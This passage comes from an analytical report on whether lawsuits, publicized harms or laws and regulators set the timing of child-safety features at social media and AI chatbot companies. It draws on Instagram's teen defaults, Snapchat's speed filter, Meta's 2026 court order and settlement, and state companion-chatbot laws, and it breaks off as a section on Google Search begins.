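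Similar records could settle the question for ChatGPT. The most useful would be OpenAI's launch calendar as it stood on 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued. If parental controls were already scheduled for September, the suit did little more than hasten the announcement. If they had no date, or one in 2026, the suit probably brought the release forward. Staffing records would show when engineers joined the project, and dated design documents would show whether OpenAI had a working prototype or only an idea at the time. Launch reviews could show whether managers held a feature back because its error rate was high, which would support the company's account, or because they feared losing usage, which would support the parents'.

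Presentations to executives are less reliable. The states showed messages in which Instagram staff discussed advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data Mosseri would see, because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he was unaware of the exchange. Staff rosters and software change logs are probably more reliable, because teams keep them to run the project.

Such records may emerge from the families' cases against OpenAI, which a California court has combined into a single proceeding, or from the eight states' suits, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes as coordinated but separately filed. OpenAI could publish its records sooner, but if they showed that it began work on a protection in January, plaintiffs could ask why users had to wait. The states' lawyers have already asked Meta why Instagram launched a nudity filter for private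 messages only in 2024, according to *Instagram questioned over years-long delay in teen safety measures* (Firstpost, 2026).

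## The view that new laws and regulators set the timing

In July 2021 Instagram began putting new users under 16 into private accounts by default. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code explains the date better than the press reports about Instagram's internal research on teenagers do. The code, which took full effect in September 2021, requires online services to give children high-privacy settings unless there is a compelling reason not to. The first of the press reports came out that same month, after Instagram had begun the change, so they can't have prompted it.

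People who think laws set the timing of safety features see this as the normal pattern. Companies know about a legal deadline months or years ahead, and it applies to all of them at once, including those that no family has sued. If this view is right, counting the days from a death to a safety feature often starts from the wrong event.

### The Design Code

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 required the Code. Baroness Beeban Kidron, who chairs the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, introduced that requirement in the House of Lords. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, called for evidence in 2018 and consulted on a draft in 2019. The Code went before Parliament in 2020, and companies then had a transition period before it took full effect.

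The Code has 15 standards and protects everyone under 18 on any service that children are likely to use. Location tracking and profiling (using a child's data to target content or advertising) must be off by default unless the company can justify having them on. The ICO enforces the Code through data protection law, which it used to fine TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for its handling of data about children under 13.

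Companies started work well before the deadline. In September 2020 Theo Bertram of TikTok told a committee of British MPs that the Code was "already changing our business operations".

### Wood's count of 128 changes

The main evidence for the legal explanation comes from *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), which lists the child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024. Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, wrote the study for the Digital Futures for Children centre, which the London School of Economics (LSE) runs with 5Rights.

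Wood's team searched the companies' websites and press coverage, and counted each change separately when one press release covered several. It recorded the date and whether the announcement mentioned a law, then sorted the changes into four types. Of the 128 changes, 63 were protections applied by default and 37 were user tools. Another 21 gave users information, such as safety warnings, and seven improved support, such as ways to report another user.

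The companies announced 42 of the changes in 2021, more than in any other year. The rise is even sharper for by-default protections.

| Period | By-default changes | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | 12 | 3 |
| 2021 | 25 | 25 |
| 2022 to early 2024 | 26 | about 12 |

Twenty-one of the 25 by-default changes in 2021 came in the summer or early autumn, around the Code's September deadline. Google permanently switched off location history for under-18s that year, and YouTube made teenagers' uploads private by default.

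The type of change is better evidence of the Code's influence than the number of changes. Until 2020 the four companies had mostly added user tools. The Code demanded protective defaults, and the companies then changed their defaults. Public anxiety about children online explains the switch to private accounts and disabled location tracking less well, because it could have led to almost any kind of safety feature.

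Some changes also applied only in certain regions. The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing children advertising based on profiling. In 2023 TikTok stopped showing personalised advertisements to 13- to 17-year-olds in the EU, and Pinterest ended targeted advertising to the same age group in the UK and EU. A scandal about advertising to children would have given both companies a reason to protect teenagers in the United States as well.

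After 5Rights showed the gaming site Poki that it was not following the Code, Poki switched to high-privacy defaults and stopped tracking users' precise location, but only in the UK. This is good evidence that the law mattered, but the deadline didn't determine when Poki acted. The changes took eight months of discussions with 5Rights, which published the case in March 2024, two and a half years after the Code took full effect.

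A company may make a change worldwide because of a local law. Snap's Jennifer Stout told US senators in October 2021 that the company had complied with the Code and was looking at how to apply it in other markets. American parents might therefore have attributed a setting that came from British law to a scandal in the United States.

### What the count can't show

Only five of the announcements Wood studied named a law. Four named the Digital Services Act, one named an EU directive on audiovisual media, and none named the Design Code. Wood thinks companies see little benefit in crediting laws because that could encourage more of them.

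The companies were more forthcoming with lawmakers. Google told a parliamentary committee in September 2021 that it had added protections for children and teenagers "to comply with the ICO Age-Appropriate Design Code". Companies have a reason to sound cooperative to the people writing the next law, but Google still said directly why it acted. Such statements make Wood's case for the Code stronger than the dates alone would.

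Wood also wrote to 50 companies asking what they had changed and why. Eight replied, with limited information. Some companies told the researchers about major changes they had never announced, so the list is incomplete. The number of announcements may also have risen partly because companies became keener to advertise their safety work.

Wood didn't count deaths, news investigations or lawsuits alongside the laws, which is a bigger problem for comparing the explanations. His figures show that changes bunched around the Code's deadline, but not whether they also bunched around harms. His published list gives only the year of each change, so a reader can't tell how many of the 21 changes from that summer and early autumn came before the September press reports. Snap also fits the pattern poorly, because it made most of its changes in 2023 even though the Code applied to it too.

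Wood oversaw the Code's development at the ICO, and 5Rights funds the centre that published his study. Readers can check the count against the companies' announcements, but they have more reason to be cautious about his conclusion that regulation drove the changes.

Children and Screens, a research organisation, gave Vermont's legislature a separate count. In *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, Mootz and Blocker found 91 changes on YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon's marketplace and Google Search between May 2018 and September 2023. They describe all 91 as "catalyzed by the Code", but their method can't establish that, because they included any change that brought a platform closer to the Code's standards, whatever the company's reason.

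One of their examples is Instagram's filter for bullying comments, which Wood dates to 2018, a year before the ICO consulted on a draft of the Code. Their count also doesn't independently confirm Wood's, because he checked his list against theirs and added a few changes he had missed.

Still, the July 2021 test favours the law over the press reports as the explanation. The reports could explain Instagram's new defaults only if the company learned of them weeks before publication and made the changes in response. Google and TikTok, which the reports weren't about, also made more changes in 2021 than in any other year.

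### Acting before a law exists

Wood says companies often make changes while a law is still under discussion, to show they can regulate themselves or to influence the standard legislators adopt. In the United States, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly wrote that social media companies were "preemptively introducing changes they hope will satisfy lawmakers" (*Members of Congress make renewed push for proposals aimed at protecting children*, Washington Examiner, 2025). Her examples included Instagram's decision to show under-18s only content comparable to a PG-13 film unless a parent opts out.

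NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, credits competition instead. Its director of government affairs told Melugin that the services had "competed aggressively" to give parents choices, and that uniform government rules threatened this competition. Competition could explain why companies keep adding parental controls, but not why several of them changed their defaults around the same legal deadline.

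The legal explanation is harder to test if companies may act before a law passes. Some legislature is nearly always considering a bill about children online, so one can connect almost any feature to a possible law. The Design Code is a better test because it had a published text and a fixed date, and the changes matched the text.

Companies also have less reason to finish preparing for a law's deadline once a court blocks the law. California passed its own version of the Design Code in 2022, but NetChoice sued, and a court blocked it in 2023.

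Regulators can prompt companies to change a product without a new legal deadline. In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and said it was considering forcing the company to suspend the service in the EU. TikTok soon announced that it would suspend the service voluntarily. The Commission had not yet proved that the app was addictive to children, so a regulator's concern about possible harm was enough to trigger the suspension without an injury or a family's lawsuit.

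### From defaults to user tools

Wood's second study covers 2024 to 2026, when the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act were taking effect. Wood recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots, according to the study's summary, 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026). Only five platforms answered his requests for information. Several large ones said they lacked the resources to do so.

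The largest category at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap changed from by-default protections in the first study to user tools, mainly parental controls, in the second. Other platforms still mostly added by-default protections, especially age assurance.

This matters because few families use the tools. Snap told the US Senate that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18, or less than 1%, had parental controls in place. *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* (5Rights Foundation, 2026) blames weak enforcement and says optional tools leave profitable but risky defaults in place.

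In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, Posos Devrani (2026) offers another reading, that the four companies had already built many of their defaults and may now prefer features that are easier to announce and harder to verify. Wood counts new changes, so a company that made teenagers' accounts private in 2021 gets no further credit for keeping them private. The shift therefore reflects recent additions, and the total number of default protections may still have grown.

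The newer laws may also have contributed. The Design Code requires protective defaults, and it requires companies that offer parental controls to tell the child about them. The Digital Services Act lists parental controls among the measures large platforms can use to reduce risks. If companies build what the law mentions, a change in its wording could shift their effort from defaults to tools.

The legal cause is clearer for age assurance than for the 2021 defaults. Posos Devrani reports that many platforms directly cite the Online Safety Act as their reason for introducing age checks. Of the 70 platforms, 46 used at least one method of checking age.

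The added effect of enforcement is less certain. The ICO had taken no formal action under the Design Code by the time of Wood's first study, yet companies had changed their defaults in time for the deadline. Enforcement increased in 2026, but LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) found no evidence yet that it was causing broader changes in strategy. Expecting enforcement may have been enough to make companies change at first, and they may have relaxed when the penalties didn't come.

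The second study's conclusion about AI companies is much less certain. Posos Devrani reports that Wood concluded the cause of their recent safety changes is unclear. Wood suggests that US court cases over children's suicides may have contributed, along with passed or pending state laws. British and European rules on chatbots have gaps. Some standalone chatbots may fall outside the Online Safety Act, and the ICO hasn't updated the Design Code for AI. Wood had good reason to credit regulation if he could, so his uncertainty deserves some weight. It also limits how far the history of social media can support the legal explanation for chatbots.

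### Harm, then law, then feature

Even when a law determines when a feature is released, a harm may have led to the law. Wood says recent British and European legislation responded to public concern and to evidence of risks to children. That concern had many sources, and the Design Code is hard to trace to a single death or scandal.

The connection between individual deaths and laws is much closer for chatbots. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have heard from parents of teenagers who died by suicide after using companion chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) says several high-profile tragedies drew attention to the risks for minors. In September 2026 California enacted a chatbot law known as Adam's Law, apparently named after Adam Raine, whose parents had sued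 OpenAI a year earlier.

When a harm leads to a law that requires a safety feature, the harm helps explain why the feature exists, but the legislature sets the date. Washington and Oregon both passed companion chatbot laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. A feature released in December 2026 to comply with them would seem very late if measured from Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, filed more than two years earlier, but it would meet the legal deadline.

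A law also applies to companies that have never been sued. A small chatbot company whose product has harmed nobody must meet the same deadline, so its users may get the protection before anything goes wrong. This follows less directly from the parents' account, in which a lawsuit changes how one company calculates its own costs.

Some new laws also make lawsuits easier. Oregon and Washington let individuals sue chatbot providers for damages in an amount set by law, according to the law firm Orrick's review, *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). In Shavell's terms, this raises the chance that a company will have to pay. A company that adds a protection before such a law takes effect may be responding to both the deadline and the prospect of being sued.

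Publicity often fails to produce a law. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* describes the hope that Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who disclosed Instagram's internal research, would move Congress to pass protections for children. The Kids Online Safety Act later passed the Senate but stalled in the House, and senators reintroduced it in 2025. Britain's Design Code was already at or near full effect when the press reported Haugen's disclosures.

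### Do chatbot features cluster before the deadlines?

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine were to take effect in 2027. Most of the laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, protect minors and respond to signs of crisis.

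Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, treats California's SB 243 as the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots for minors. Gluck treats the Washington and Oregon laws as a new generation that also covers design features meant to keep users engaged. New York added a second law in October 2026. The table gives the main dates.

| Law | Takes effect | Some main requirements |
|---|---|---|
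| New York, AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users to crisis services, disclose that the user is talking to an AI |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Disclosures and safety protocols, including crisis lines |
| Washington, HB 2225, and Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Similar protections, plus limits on design that keeps users engaged |
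| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Ban 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, require age assurance |

The features of 2025 seem at first to cluster before the first two deadlines. OpenAI introduced break reminders 93 days before New York's law took effect and announced details of its parental controls 64 days before. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors a week before the law took effect.

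But the Raine lawsuit, the Senate hearing with bereaved parents and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry came in the same few months. The dates therefore fit the parents' explanation as well as the legal one. A later section considers whether statistics can distinguish between the two explanations.

The text of the laws is more informative, and overall it matches the features much less closely than the Design Code's did. New York's law and SB 243 focus on disclosure and responses to suicide risk, but OpenAI says its training against self-harm instructions began long before either law. Neither law required the parental controls that OpenAI announced in September 2025, or a ban like Character.AI's. Break reminders are a closer match, since SB 243 requires them at least every three hours for users a company knows to be minors. OpenAI introduced its reminders while that bill was still before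 the legislature, but it gave them to users generally.

Character.AI's ban may have had more to do with possible future laws and regulators' questions. Hersey and Whitford (2025) reported in *Character.AI to stop children from chatting with bots after regulatory feedback* that the company cited those questions. The ban resembles the Senate bill on companion platforms, and a company that expects such a law can gain some goodwill by acting first.

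OpenAI began releasing age prediction on 20 January 2026, 19 days after SB 243 took effect, so the company was late if it built the system to meet that deadline. The growing set of laws that make age assurance more important is a better explanation, but only for the system's later expansion. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's new law requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the state signed it alongside other measures, including limits on chatbot sessions. The UK government said in June 2026 that it would require chatbots to keep under-18s away from features built for sexually explicit interaction. These decisions could explain why OpenAI expanded age prediction, but not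 why it created the system, which it had announced before any of them.

The laws due on 1 January 2027 offer a cleaner test, provided the test considers more than the date. So many laws are taking effect that almost any new feature will appear shortly before one of them. If the laws set the timing, several companies, including some that nobody has sued, will add the particular protections the laws require.

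New York's second law also tests the explanation based on development time. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies have little time to prepare. The governor's office had announced the signing by 28 October 2026, which left 65 days before the deadline. The law requires several methods of age assurance, including one that doesn't rely on government identification. OpenAI began releasing its age prediction system 126 days after announcing it, so a company that meets New York's deadline with a comparable system probably started work before the governor signed the law.

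## Social media: protections set against harms and court cases

Instagram launched in October 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT, so there has been much longer for social media companies to add protections and for courts to rule on them. The table gives the dates of eight changes at Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat. The publicized harm in each row is the first widely reported case behind that change.

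| Safety feature | Product or function launched | Publicized harm | Legal or political event | Date of feature | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram bans graphic self-harm images | October 2010 | 22 January 2019 (Molly Russell) | Late January 2019: UK health secretary writes to companies | 7 February 2019 | 16 days after the coverage |
| Facebook suspends rule-breakers from livestreaming | April 2016 | January 2017 (assault in Chicago) | 15 May 2019: Christchurch Call summit | 14 May 2019 | 28 months after the Chicago case, 60 days after the Christchurch attack |
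| Instagram lets users hide like counts | October 2010 | None specific | None | 26 May 2021 | No starting date |
| Instagram makes new accounts private for under-16s | October 2010 | No single case | 2 September 2021: UK Design Code takes full effect | 27 July 2021 | 37 days before the deadline |
| Snapchat drops its speed filter | 2013 | April 2016 (crash in Georgia) | 4 May 2021: ruling in *Lemmon v. Snap* | 17 June 2021 | 62 months after the first suit, 44 days after the ruling |
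| Instagram releases "Take a Break" | October 2010 | 14 September 2021 (leaked research) | 8 December 2021: Senate hearing | 7 December 2021 | 84 days after the reports, one day before the hearing |
| Instagram launches Teen Accounts | October 2010 | 14 September 2021 (leaked research) | 24 October 2023: states sue Meta | 17 September 2024 | 36 months after the reports, 11 months after the suit |
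| Meta limits teenagers' daily and overnight use | Facebook 2004, Instagram 2010 | 14 September 2021 (leaked research) | 26 August 2026: consent judgment | Due late February 2027 | 65 months after the reports, 40 months after the suit, 6 months after the judgment |

The fastest responses followed news coverage and required little sacrifice from the companies. The only change that limits how long teenagers can use the apps comes more than five years after the first reports, and a court had to order it. Eight hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but most have enough detail to suggest why each change came when it did.

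### Rules written after news coverage

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after viewing a large amount of material about self-harm and depression on Instagram and other sites. Her death became national news only on 22 January 2019, when the BBC broadcast an interview with her father, who partly blamed Instagram. Within days the health secretary, Matt Hancock, wrote to social media companies and warned that the government could legislate. On 7 February Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced a ban on graphic images of self-harm and said the app would keep milder ones out of search and recommendations.

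In this case, the effect of the death is unusually easy to separate from the effect of the publicity. Fourteen months passed between the death and the interview without any known change to these rules, and the ban came 16 days after the interview. Hancock's letter came so soon after the interview that the dates can't show how much each contributed to the ban.

Instagram could act this quickly partly because it didn't have to build much. It had banned posts that encouraged self-harm since 2012, and the new rule extended the ban to graphic images that people shared for other reasons. It added drawings and memes to the ban in October 2019. The first official finding about the cause of Molly's death came more than three years after the rule on graphic images, when a coroner concluded in 2022 that online material had contributed to it.

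The trigger for Facebook's livestreaming rule is harder to identify. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook Live. By Facebook's count, fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, but the company removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Sixty days after the attack, Facebook announced that anyone who broke its most serious rules even once would lose access to livestreaming for a set period, such as 30 days. Previously it had usually taken down the post and blocked people only if they kept offending.

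Facebook had known about the general danger for more than two years, since four people in Chicago streamed their assault on a man with a disability in January 2017. The Christchurch attack was far worse, and governments also reacted to it. In early April 2019, Australia made it a crime for companies to leave such videos up. Facebook announced its rule the day before political leaders met in Paris to sign the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments on extremist material online. Facebook probably made the rule because of the attack, but the summit better explains the timing of the announcement.

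The rule also barred people from Facebook Live only after they had broken Facebook's rules, so an attacker with no previous violations could still have broadcast.

### Announcements before a hearing or a vote

On 14 September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram's internal research into the app's effects on teenage girls. Frances Haugen, who had disclosed the research, testified to the Senate on 5 October. Five days later a Facebook executive, Nick Clegg, said on television that Instagram would introduce a feature urging teenagers to take a break. Instagram began testing it in November and released it in the United States and five other countries on 7 December. Mosseri testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day.

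Instagram's break reminder was already in testing a month before the hearing, so the hearing can't have prompted the work, but it probably determined the release date. The September reports and Haugen's testimony are more likely to have started or sped up the project. The idea wasn't new, since YouTube had offered a break reminder since 2018. Because the reminder was optional, Instagram had something to show the senators without interrupting many people's scrolling.

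Instagram made teenagers' accounts private by default in two steps. The first, in July 2021, covered only new users under 16, and the UK's Design Code is the best explanation for its timing. Teenagers who already had public accounts received a notification about the benefits of switching to private. The second step was Teen Accounts, which launched in September 2024 and made private accounts the default for all under-16s, including existing users, and for 16- and 17-year-olds who joined after that. Under-16s needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. A 15-year-old who had a public account in July 2021 therefore received only the notification, and had turned 18 by the time Teen Accounts launched.

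Several events could explain the date of the second step, Instagram's Teen Accounts. The states had sued Meta 11 months before, and the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act seven weeks before. A House committee took up the bill the day after Instagram's announcement. In its 2026 statement on the settlement, *Meta's Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, the company credited years of "listening, learning, and building" with parents and experts, and didn't mention the lawsuits as a reason for Teen Accounts. The dates fit pressure from the courts and from Congress equally well, though a project of this size had probably begun before the committee scheduled its vote.

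### Like counts, a protection without a scandal

In spring 2019 Instagram began a test in Canada that hid the number of likes on other people's posts. No death, lawsuit or hearing about like counts preceded the test. Instagram said it wanted people to pay attention to what their friends shared instead of how many likes the posts got. It extended the test to more countries that year and in May 2021 gave all users the option to hide the counts.

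This protection was only partly anticipatory. Critics had already linked likes to anxiety, and coverage of Molly Russell's death had put Instagram's effect on young people in the news a few months before. Still, nobody outside the company appears to have forced the change, which supports the companies' claim that they do some safety work unprompted.

Instagram took two years to test hiding like counts, and then released a weak version that left the counts visible unless a user chose to hide them. That option had existed for five years when two court orders in August 2026 required Meta to hide the counts from teenagers by default.

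### *Lemmon v. Snap* and the speed filter

Snapchat's speed filter, introduced in 2013, overlaid the user's speed on a photo or video. Some young users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed of 100 miles an hour. In April 2016 a Georgia man sued Snap, Snapchat's maker, alleging that a teenage driver had hit his car while trying to reach that speed with the filter.

In May 2017 three young men died when their car left the road in Wisconsin, shortly after one of them had used Snapchat's speed filter to record a speed of 123 miles an hour. The parents of two of them sued Snap in May 2019, and a district judge dismissed the case under Section 230. On 4 May 2021 the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Lemmon v. Snap*. The court reasoned that the parents were suing Snap over the design of its own product, including the filter and an alleged reward system, and not over anything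 a user had published. It held that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product is independent of any role as a publisher.

The court decided only that the case could continue. It didn't decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash, and it didn't order Snap to change anything. Yet 44 days later Snap said it was removing the filter.

Snap said that hardly anyone still used the filter. If so, removing it cost the company almost nothing, and under the Hand test even a small chance of a fatal crash would have justified removing it years earlier. In their complaint, the parents cited news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier crashes and another lawsuit, all from before the Wisconsin deaths. Snap had responded with a warning not to use the filter while driving. Snap was much more likely to have to pay for such crashes in June 2021 than in April,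 although the filter was no more dangerous.

That makes the speed filter the closest match in the table to Shavell's model, in which a company acts once it expects to be liable. Snap never said the ruling was its reason, but the declining use it cited doesn't explain why it acted that June. The ruling also helped open the way for the later design suits against Meta.

### Two verdicts in two days

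New Mexico sued Meta on 5 December 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that the case began with an undercover operation in which state investigators posed as a teenage girl online. On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. Jurors had to count how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly told them of the risks. They set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million.

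The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to the plaintiff, a young woman identified as K.G.M. Jurors voted 10 to 2 that the companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and YouTube said it would appeal the one in Los Angeles.

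Neither jury ordered a safety feature. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so it takes in $375 million in less than a day. But many similar cases were pending. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the Inquirer that two or three more losses in Los Angeles would "probably prompt settlements". Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, warned that higher courts might reduce or overturn the verdicts.

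### The New Mexico order

In the second phase of the state's case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. Fortune reported that before this phase began, Meta said it might have to withdraw its platforms from New Mexico if it couldn't reach a workable solution with the attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who called this a "PR stunt".

On 6 August 2026 the judge ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*. Of the new money, $420 million is for treating harms to young people, according to Source NM. The judge reduced the state's request partly because other social media companies share the blame. In October another judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a separate case about privacy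 and content moderation on Facebook, according to the Associated Press's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

The August order also requires changes to Instagram and Facebook for five years. The best-known change limits each minor to a combined 90 hours a month on the two platforms. The order also bars minors from romantic or sexualized conversations with Meta's chatbots.

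The judge's reasoning in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) explains why some features changed and others didn't. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop polluting but not to close. The judge accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. But the comparison also limited what he was willing to order.

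The judge agreed with the state that autoplay, endless scrolling, algorithmic recommendations and like counts together encourage addictive or problematic use. But he left the first three alone because they determine how users see other people's posts, so restricting them raises problems under Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. Meta's competitors also use these features, and he had power only over Meta. He did restrict notifications and like counts, which have less to do with content. A court can therefore bring about a safety feature and still leave out the one critics most want. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed by the omission.

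The judge faced a similar obstacle with age checks. Federal privacy law restricts collecting data from children under 13, so he concluded that he couldn't order Meta to demand it, even to establish a child's age. He adopted measures Meta had proposed, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". Most of the measures he adopted against problematic use also came from Meta's proposals.

The order came 32 months after the lawsuit, but it has not yet guaranteed teenagers anything by a particular date. It sets deadlines for a few tasks, such as trying to develop a model within two years that detects children under 13, but none for the 90-hour limit. Meta said it would appeal, and Torrez expected that to take "months, if not years". If Meta posts a bond, the order's five-year term pauses during the appeal, so the company can't use up the term by litigating.

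### The settlement with the states

The larger case grew out of the 2021 news reports. Attorneys general from both parties began an investigation, and many of their states sued on 24 October 2023. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case for Meta before trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. The trial began on 18 August. Meta settled in its second week, while Mosseri was testifying and before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified.

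It isn't possible to say which of these events led Meta to settle. The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, so the spring verdicts didn't start the talks. But by August Meta had lost twice before juries and once before Judge Biedscheid, and it had told the court that penalties in this case could reach $1.4 trillion. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that legal experts thought a sum that large unlikely or impossible. But even a small chance of paying a fraction of it would have made settling attractive.

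The judge entered the consent judgment on 26 August. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admits no wrongdoing. The table compares the judgment's main terms with those of the New Mexico order.

| Term for users under 18 | New Mexico order | Consent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit across Instagram and Facebook | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day unless a parent lifts it |
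| Overnight | No notifications from 10pm to 7am | No notifications from 10pm to 7am, and no feeds from midnight to 6am unless a parent allows it |
| School hours | No notifications from 8am to 3pm | No notifications from 8am to 3pm |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| Autoplay and personalised feeds | No change | Teenagers or their parents can turn them off |
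| Deadline for the time limit | None | Late February 2027 |
| Payment | $567 million, plus the $375 million verdict | About $12 billion to $17 billion over ten years |

The consent judgment's limit of two hours a day comes to 60 hours in a 30-day month, compared with 90 under New Mexico's order. However, the consent judgment doesn't count messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes, according to PPC Land (2026), and a parent can lift the limit. New Mexico's order lists no such exceptions, but because its limit is monthly, a teenager there could spend nine hours a day on Instagram for the first ten days of the month.

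The settlement also covers features that Judge Biedscheid thought he couldn't change. Because Meta agreed to the terms, nobody had to decide whether a court could impose an alternative to the personalised feed. In exchange for Meta's agreement, the settlement made these protections optional. Meta must regularly offer teenagers a chronological feed of accounts they follow, but the personalised feed stays on until somebody switches.

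### Money and limits that depend on rivals

Meta says teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the New Mexico judge shared the worry. To address this, the settlement tightens the rules if competitors accept similar ones.

If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt comparable limits and age checks, whether through a settlement, by law or voluntarily with an audit, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app and two hours in total. The overnight block then runs from 10pm to 7am, and the time limits last ten years instead of five. About $5 billion of the payment also depends on the rivals adopting the limits and on large rivals paying comparable sums, which gives the states a strong financial reason to pursue the other companies. Meta's public appeal named only TikTok and YouTube, although the agreement also includes Snap.

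The guaranteed part is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a total of up to $17 billion, while Meta said about $18 billion, apparently including a separate deal with Texas.

If Meta agrees to tighter time limits with another state within two years, the settling states get them as well. Tighter limits may therefore spread within the country, but Meta said the new protections will apply only in the United States (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*). Some companies had applied the changes required by Britain's Design Code worldwide. A court order gives a company less reason to extend a change to other countries, particularly when the change reduces how much people use its product.

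### What the settlement added

Some of the settlement's terms cover protections that Meta already had. Meta agreed to maintain private accounts for teenagers and its limits on mature content. It says it already blocked teenagers from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and that the settlement adds a ban on extreme makeup filters. The settlement prevents Meta from quietly withdrawing the older protections. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid noted that Meta had made "significant improvements" during the litigation and similarly barred it from weakening them without permission.

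The enforceable daily limit and overnight block are the clearest case in the table of a court causing a protection, although the news reports that prompted the states' investigation also contributed. Teen Accounts had already reminded teenagers to leave Instagram after an hour and muted notifications overnight, but a teenager could ignore the reminder and keep scrolling through the night. Meta might eventually have built a stricter version without the lawsuit, but it had years to do so after the first reports, and nothing in its public record suggests it planned to.

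Most of the changes aren't due yet. The first large group, due in late December 2026, includes the option of a chronological feed, a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses after 60 and 90 minutes in a day. The time limit and overnight block follow by late February 2027. Meta has until August 2027 to introduce a new age-assurance system. If Meta uses outside technology, the system may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. These limits are looser at first if Meta uses its own technology.

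An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and publish summaries. Only the participating governments can enforce the agreement, but individuals and school districts can continue their own suits against Meta, according to JURIST.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, called the settlement a "significant milestone" but objected that it lets Meta define harm. He compared the time limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day, since what they see in that time may be as harmful as before. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler that it isn't clear which features do the most damage, and that evidence about any single feature will be weaker than evidence about the combination. The settlement does at least require Meta to give the auditor data on how well the pauses work.

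The agreement's plan for bringing in competitors also has a gap because it excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots. A new social media app can count as a rival if enough teenagers use it, but Meta's stricter limits can take effect without any chatbot company accepting similar rules. A teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram can then switch to a chatbot for the rest of the evening.

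## Search engines: early filters and later corrections

Google released SafeSearch, a filter for sexually explicit results, in 2000, when the company was about two years old. No major lawsuit had demanded it, and no known lawsuit prompted the other seven protections in the table. By contrast, a court imposed Instagram's strictest time limits.

| Protection in Google Search | Date | Most likely trigger | Person at risk | Does the query reveal the danger? |
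|---|---|---|---|---|
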